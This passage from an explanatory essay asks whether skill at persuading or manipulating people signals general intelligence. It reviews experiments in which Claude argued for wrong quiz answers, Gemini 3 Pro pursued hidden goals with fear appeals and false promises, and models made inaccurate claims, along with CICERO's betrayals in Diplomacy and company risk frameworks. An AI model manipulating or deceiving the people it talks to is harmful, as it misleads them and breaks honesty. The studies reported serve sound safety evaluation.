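The premise does have some support, though. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* describes a mathematical model in which animals that cooperate give cheats something to exploit. In this model, deception lasts only if it works less well as it becomes more common. *Risks from AI persuasion* also mentions an evolutionary argument that there shouldn't be easy ways for an untrusted party to manipulate a person, presumably because people who were easy to exploit would have left fewer descendants. But a swindler can use the same trick for years by moving on to people who haven't seen it.

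The best reply is to make the indicator more demanding. The swindler's email succeeds because he can ignore the 99,999 people in every 100,000 who don't pay. Testers could instead choose 100 people at random, each with a reason to refuse, and require the system to persuade those particular people. A program with one trick would fail with nearly all of them. If a system persuaded 30 and had to use different approaches to do so, the result would be much harder to explain unless the system had some understanding of people.

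Winning over people whom the testers chose can be much stronger evidence of general intelligence than influencing many people somehow, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 90% of generally intelligent systems can influence many people somehow, but so can 60% of other systems. If we start with a 10% probability that a system is generally intelligent, seeing it influence many people raises that probability to only about 14%. Now suppose 60% of generally intelligent systems can win over people whom the testers chose, but only 5% of other systems can. Seeing a system do this raises the probability from 10% to about 57%, even though fewer generally intelligent systems can do it.

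Testers would also have to rule out advantages that have nothing to do with intelligence. People are easier to persuade if the persuader has read all their emails, or if they believe the persuader is their doctor. For a fair comparison, human persuaders would need the same information, time and apparent authority as the machine.

### Intelligent people who manipulate badly

Plenty of intelligent people are hopeless at manipulation. A brilliant mathematician may be unable to flatter a dean or tell a convincing lie. Others could probably do it but don't want to. Psychologists use the term "Machiavellianism" for a personality trait that helps, an ability to detach oneself from conventional morality and emotion in order to deceive people better. (Byrne complains that readers confuse it with his hypothesis.)

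Some rough evidence suggests that influence and intelligence do not always go together. Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* reproduces the average scores of Swedish men in various occupations on the army's cognitive entrance tests.

| Occupation | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 |
| Economists | 1.0 |
| Political scientists | 0.9 |
| Heads of companies with at least 250 employees | 0.85 |
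| Members of parliament | 0.7 |
| Mayors | 0.6 |
| Heads of companies with 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 |

Mayors have to win over voters and colleagues, but they scored lower than the political scientists who study them. This is weak evidence about manipulation, because people become mayors for many reasons and not all mayors manipulate others. Intelligence probably helps, since every group in the table scored above average and the heads of large companies scored higher than the heads of small ones.

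Supporters can treat the ability to manipulate people as an indicator of general intelligence without claiming that it is necessary. Owning many chess books, for example, suggests that someone plays well, but many strong players own few. A machine's failure to manipulate people is therefore little evidence that it lacks intelligence. The failure counts for more under a definition that requires the full range of human abilities, since persuasion and deception are among them.

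### Whether returns diminish

Barak and Edelman's own argument is about systems more intelligent than people. They accept that AI will surpass people in many technical and creative fields, but they are sceptical that it will do so in social manipulation. They write that anybody who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy knows that an intelligence advantage brings diminishing returns. They expect diminishing returns in long-term strategy too, because the real world is too chaotic for even a very intelligent planner to predict far ahead.

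The dog may be a misleading example because it can't follow an argument or weigh a promise about next week, so a cleverer speaker has little to work with. Even so, a trainer can teach a dog to drop a bone on command in a few weeks. Adults understand promises, stories and threats to their reputation, so a manipulator has many more ways to influence them. But adults are also better than dogs at noticing when somebody is trying to trick them, so their greater understanding also helps them resist manipulation.

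Humphrey's account suggests why greater intelligence might keep helping in dealings with people after it has stopped helping in practical work. He observed that even Einstein couldn't score more than 100% in a school exam, and he thought most practical problems have a similar ceiling. A contest with a clever opponent has no such ceiling, because each improvement on one side makes the task harder for the other.

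*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* answers the objection with an analogy to the board game Go. AI systems beat the best human players with strategies those players hadn't imagined, and a superintelligent system might likewise discover forms of manipulation that people can't defend against. The analogy is imperfect because a Go program can play millions of games against itself and get each result immediately, whereas a manipulator has to wait for real people to react, and they may warn one another. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could partly overcome these limits, since it would see many reactions every day.

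If Barak and Edelman are right, an inept persuader might win over 5 of 100 reluctant people, a very skilled one 40, and a system far more intelligent than any human 45. Manipulation could still be an indicator of roughly human-level social ability, because the gap between 5 and 40 is large, but it would be a poor way to tell human level from anything higher. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 40% and 45%, testers would need about 1,500 people for each persuader.

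### Altman's prediction

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted in an October 2023 post, reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, that AI would become superhuman at persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". If he is right, exceptional skill at persuasion would be an early sign that general intelligence is coming, but a poor test of whether a system has it, since the skill could appear years earlier.

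One reason to expect this order is commercial. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes persuasion as a natural and profitable use of AI models that is easy to train for. A company that sells advertising already records which messages people respond to, and it can train a model on those records without making the model better at anything else.

One participant in the online discussion *slightly super persuasion will do* guessed the opposite order, with superhuman mathematics and programming arriving long before superhuman persuasion. A computer can check a proof or run a program at once, so a model gets quick and reliable feedback, while it can take weeks to find out whether somebody has really changed their mind. The participant doubted this guess, however, because language models could already argue quite well.

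A better reply for supporters of the indicator is that Altman compared superhuman persuasion with superhuman general intelligence. A system might reach human-level general intelligence first, then become superhuman at persuasion, and only later become superhuman at everything else. In that case, his prediction would be correct, and every superhuman persuader would still have at least human-level general intelligence. Evidence against the indicator would be a system that became better than people at changing minds despite large gaps in its other abilities, such as being unable to learn a new job or remember the previous week.

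## What persuasion experiments say about the indicator

By 2026, language models were changing more minds in text conversations than champion debaters and professional fundraisers. This would support persuasion as an indicator of general intelligence if more capable models persuaded better without special training, and if they succeeded by working out what each person believes and wants. The case for the indicator would be weaker if training or instructions aimed only at persuasion worked just as well, or if the models won by making more claims than a person has time to type.

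### Measuring a change of mind

In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to a persuader, and then rate it again. Their ratings may also change for other reasons, such as having thought about the question after first answering it. A control group therefore rates the statement twice without talking to a persuader, and the researchers subtract that group's change from the change among those who did.

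Suppose average agreement with building more prisons rises from 40 to 52 among people who talked to a chatbot, and from 40 to 43 in the control group. The chatbot's average effect is 12 − 3, or 9 percentage points. This could mean that everyone moved by 9 points, or that a fifth of them moved by 45 and the rest didn't move.

A persuader can look much more powerful in an experiment that has no control group. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading successfully. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question.

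| Condition | Correct answers | Difference from people who took the quiz alone |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% | |
| Person arguing for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 points |
| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
| Person arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 points |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 points |

When Claude argued for wrong answers, people got about 45% of the questions wrong, only 15 points more than the roughly 30% they got wrong on their own. The table makes Claude look better at misleading people than at helping them because people already knew most of the answers, which left more room to mislead them. In net terms, Claude corrected about 41% of the mistakes people would have made alone and spoiled about 22% of their right answers.

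People give up nothing when they change a rating, and they may soon change it back. Some researchers therefore contact participants again weeks or months later, or give them a chance to act on their opinion, such as by donating money.

### Contests with human persuaders

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the persuader received personal information about the opponent. With that information, GPT-4 had 81.7% higher odds than a human debater of increasing its opponent's agreement. If the human had a 50% chance of doing so, GPT-4 would have about a 65% chance, with a plausible range of 56% to 72%. Without the information, GPT-4's odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

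In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude was more persuasive than humans who had money at stake. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude supported 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. The researchers later tested DeepSeek v3 and compared it with the same human persuaders. It was no better than them overall, but it was better at misleading people.

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people, with an average gap of 0.02 standard deviations. This average is a poor guide to what newer models can do in conversation, because the search for studies ended in May 2025 and several of the studies had GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 write a single short message. The results also varied a lot between studies,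 and 12 estimates are too few to establish why.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave the human persuaders a much better chance. They analysed 18,978 conversations from four experiments. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals, usually for about 14 minutes. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini.

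The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another group was the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The professional canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

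| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

(The last row comes from a second experiment, in which the AI's own effect was slightly different.)

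For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them. They could also reread their old conversations and see what the AI would have written at any point. They improved by about one point, which could be chance. Across the first two experiments, no human's estimated persuasiveness exceeded the AI's average.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Participants gave about 21p more than the control group after talking to Claude Opus 4.6, and about 7p more after talking to a canvasser. The AI was about three times as effective, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be between 1.5p and 11.6p.

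Most of the change in opinion didn't last. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes an effect that lasted better: conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 21%, and the reduction was still there two months later.

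These contests also suited a machine, because everyone communicated in writing with strangers, and the human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A canvasser who is good on a doorstep may be much less effective in a chat window. Still, the experiments meet part of the demanding standard that a supporter of the indicator should want, because the testers chose whom the AI had to persuade. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. But these people had little to lose by changing their minds about a policy, unlike a tenant whom somebody is trying to persuade to leave his home.

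### Size, training and instructions

If persuasion is a sign of general ability, more capable models should be better at it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, by having 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models.

To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave open models of very different sizes the same training in conversation. Each tenfold increase in the computation used to build a model added about 1.8 points to its persuasive effect, or nearly 7 points between the smallest model and the largest. This result supports the indicator, because larger models are generally more capable and nobody had trained these specifically to persuade.

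The link between computation and persuasion was much weaker among models that companies had trained in their own ways. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, ahead of GPT-4.5 at 10.5 and Grok-3 at 9.1, although both of those models probably took far more computation to build. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o, about the same size but with different later training, had an effect of 8.6 points. The 3.2-point gap between the two versions was about as large as the gain the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation.

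The researchers also trained a program to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, a model drafted at least 12 replies and the program picked the one it rated most persuasive. This added an average of 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of two open models. The effect of the smaller one, Llama-3.1-8B, rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

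A small model with modest abilities matched one of the leading models of the time, but a much more capable model, a specially trained GPT-4o, chose its replies. The result therefore doesn't show that a weak system can persuade this well by itself, so it is weaker evidence against the indicator than it seems.

Instructions also affected how persuasive the models were. Models told only to "be as persuasive as you can" had an average effect of 8.3 points, compared with 10.6 for models told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Instructions based on moral reframing (arguing from the other person's values) and deep canvassing (which involves a lot of sympathetic listening) both did worse than the basic instruction, although they rely more on understanding the individual.

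General capability therefore helps a model persuade, but developers can also add several points by changing its training or instructions, so a more persuasive model isn't necessarily more capable. To use persuasion as an indicator, testers would have to compare models with similar training and the same instructions, which is difficult when companies keep their training methods secret.

### The right argument or a great many arguments

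The argument for the indicator depends on the assumption that a persuader needs to understand the person it is talking to. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this by giving some models information about the participant, such as age, political views and reasons for holding an opinion. This made the models only 0.43 points more persuasive on average, and no method of using the information added more than 1 point.

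Salvi and colleagues had found a much larger benefit from tailoring, but with only 150 debates in each condition. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* reports an experiment in which GPT-4 messages tailored to as many as nine personal attributes worked no better, on average, than a well-written general message. A small benefit seems more likely, at least when models argue about politics with strangers.

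A model can also use what someone says during the conversation. If a woman mentions she is worried about her pension, the model can explain how the policy would affect pensions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. This may be because the model adapted to each person, or because a conversation has room for more arguments.

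Researchers could separate these explanations by showing some people a transcript of the model's conversation with somebody else. If the transcript persuaded them as much as their own conversation with the model would have, adapting to the individual would contribute little to persuasion.

The evidence that the number of arguments matters is stronger. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues counted the factual claims in each conversation. Across 13 groups of conversations, differences in the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation. Its average message was 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

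The researchers then limited the AI's messages to human speed and length. It made about 12 claims per conversation, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This is better evidence than the correlation because the researchers imposed the limit themselves. But the limit also changed the speed and length of the messages, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims.

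It is unclear why making more claims would make a model more persuasive. Each claim may persuade people a little, or a long list may look like a strong case. A model that makes 37 claims is also more likely to include one that matters to a particular person, even if it can't predict which one. None of these explanations requires the model to understand the person it is trying to persuade.

The number of claims can't explain everything, however. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims but was no more persuasive, so the debaters must have got more out of each claim or persuaded people in some other way. The slowed AI's result is also impressive, because speed explains why the AI beat the experts but not how it matched coached champions at their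 own pace.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of its claims were inaccurate. In the 2025 experiments, the model made about six claims in an average conversation, and 16% were inaccurate. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced about 22 claims per conversation, and about 30% were inaccurate.

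When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Falsehoods in persuasive messages seem to be a side effect of producing so many claims, rather than what makes the messages persuasive.

Liu and colleagues' quiz tested whether a model adapts when people begin to distrust it. On the first question, Claude's success rate was about 13 percentage points higher than the human persuaders'. It then fell by about one point with each further question while theirs stayed about the same, so Claude's lead was about 4 points by the tenth. Claude's rate fell mainly on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. When people remained confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they were less likely to follow its advice afterwards.

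This supports the idea that people learn to resist a persuader who misleads them. But it also shows that Claude could beat paid human persuaders over ten questions without overcoming that resistance. A human-level manipulator would have to keep someone's trust for longer, or win it back.

Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude benefited from sounding certain, because it used more words such as "completely" and "totally". But in experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the AI used fewer such words than people did and still persuaded better. Sounding certain may help in a short quiz, but a model can evidently beat human persuaders without it.

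### Persuasive systems with large gaps

Claude Opus 4.6 was the best persuader in the 2026 experiments, but it scored only 0.50% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. The harness may explain part of that failure. Claude Opus 4.1, another of the persuaders, succeeded in only 36% of Slater and colleagues' tasks that required it to create a false belief by moving people and objects.

These gaps weaken the premise that a system able to steer people probably has most other human abilities. The earlier example, which used invented numbers, assumed that only 5% of systems without general intelligence could win over people the testers chose. Success therefore raised the probability that a system is generally intelligent from 10% to 57%. If 40% of those systems could do it, the probability would rise to only about 14%.

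Someone who agrees with Chen and colleagues that language models already have general intelligence would count Claude Opus 4.6 as a success for the indicator. The gaps matter more if the question is whether a system has the full range of human abilities.

Meta's CICERO is an older example, and a clearer one, because Meta built it only to play *Diplomacy*. The game's seven players negotiate in private, form alliances and often betray one another. In 40 online games in 2022, CICERO scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. A language model trained on *Diplomacy* conversations wrote its messages, while a separate planning program predicted what the other players would do and chose its moves.

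CICERO had to predict people, get them to cooperate and plan ahead, as a persuader must according to the argument for the indicator. But it had these abilities only within the game. Its success is evidence that influencing opponents takes social and strategic skill, and that engineers can build that skill into a system with hardly any other abilities.

### Experiments on manipulation

A change in someone's opinion doesn't show whether the persuader used fair methods. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured a model's methods and its results separately. In this Google DeepMind study, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India made decisions about public policy, investments or food supplements.

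Some participants discussed the decision with Gemini 3 Pro, which had been given a hidden goal, such as getting them to put more money in a risky fund. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false promises. In the other, they gave it the goal without suggesting manipulation and told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that favoured one option.

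In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when the researchers had asked for manipulation, compared with 8.8% when they hadn't. But the two versions were about equally successful at changing people's minds. On investments, the manipulative version did better on one of four measures, whether people became more convinced of a view they already held. On supplements, it was the only version that changed more people's minds than the cards did.

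Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to end in success, while those in which it disparaged other groups of people were more likely to. These are only correlations, so the appeals did not necessarily backfire. The model may have appealed to guilt because somebody was already resisting.

Results also differed by country and subject. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India responded differently from those in Britain or the United States. A single score for "ability to manipulate" would therefore depend heavily on whom the testers recruited and what they asked participants to decide. The study had no human persuaders, so it can't show whether Gemini manipulates people as well as a human would.

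*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025) reports a smaller trial, with 233 people, that compared an AI system given only a manipulative aim with one also given established psychological strategies. The two systems influenced people's choices in hypothetical situations about equally. Someone who wants to manipulate people with AI may therefore need little expertise. The result is harder to interpret for the indicator, because the model may have already learned effective strategies from its training text.

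The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that researchers still have a limited understanding of how AI manipulation works, and don't know whether AI systems can instil false beliefs as easily as true ones. Ethics limits what they can find out. They can mislead people about a quiz question and explain afterwards, but they can't persuade someone to give up their savings in an experiment.

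### How companies and regulators use the measure

Companies and regulators treat persuasion mainly as a possible danger rather than as evidence of general intelligence. They have disagreed about how closely to monitor it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tracks AI abilities that could cause severe harm. The first version listed persuasion as one of four categories, along with cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The company graded each risk from low to critical. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion and tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself.

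OpenAI announced that it would deal with persuasion in other ways, including its rules for how models should behave, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal. The framework no longer has a threshold for persuasion, but this doesn't mean OpenAI thinks its models are unpersuasive.

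Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the opposite direction by adding harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a Critical Capability Level, a threshold at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra precautions. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), it covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations.

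In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) still described the threshold as exploratory. The threshold remains in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, considers the update an improvement but criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability.

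Such a threshold is hard to apply to the experiments. An effect of 13 points on a policy question is substantial, but most of it disappears within months, and the participants had little at stake. A company could reasonably conclude either that its model is far from the threshold or that nobody has tested the model in the situations that matter.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. Signing the code is voluntary. By signing it, OpenAI agreed to assess a risk that it had removed from its own framework three months earlier. The code helps companies comply with the European Union's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models the Commission can enforce from August 2026.

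The Act also bans some manipulative uses of AI, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues think testers should also look for manipulative methods that haven't yet harmed anyone, because before release a company can observe how its model behaves but can't yet know the consequences.
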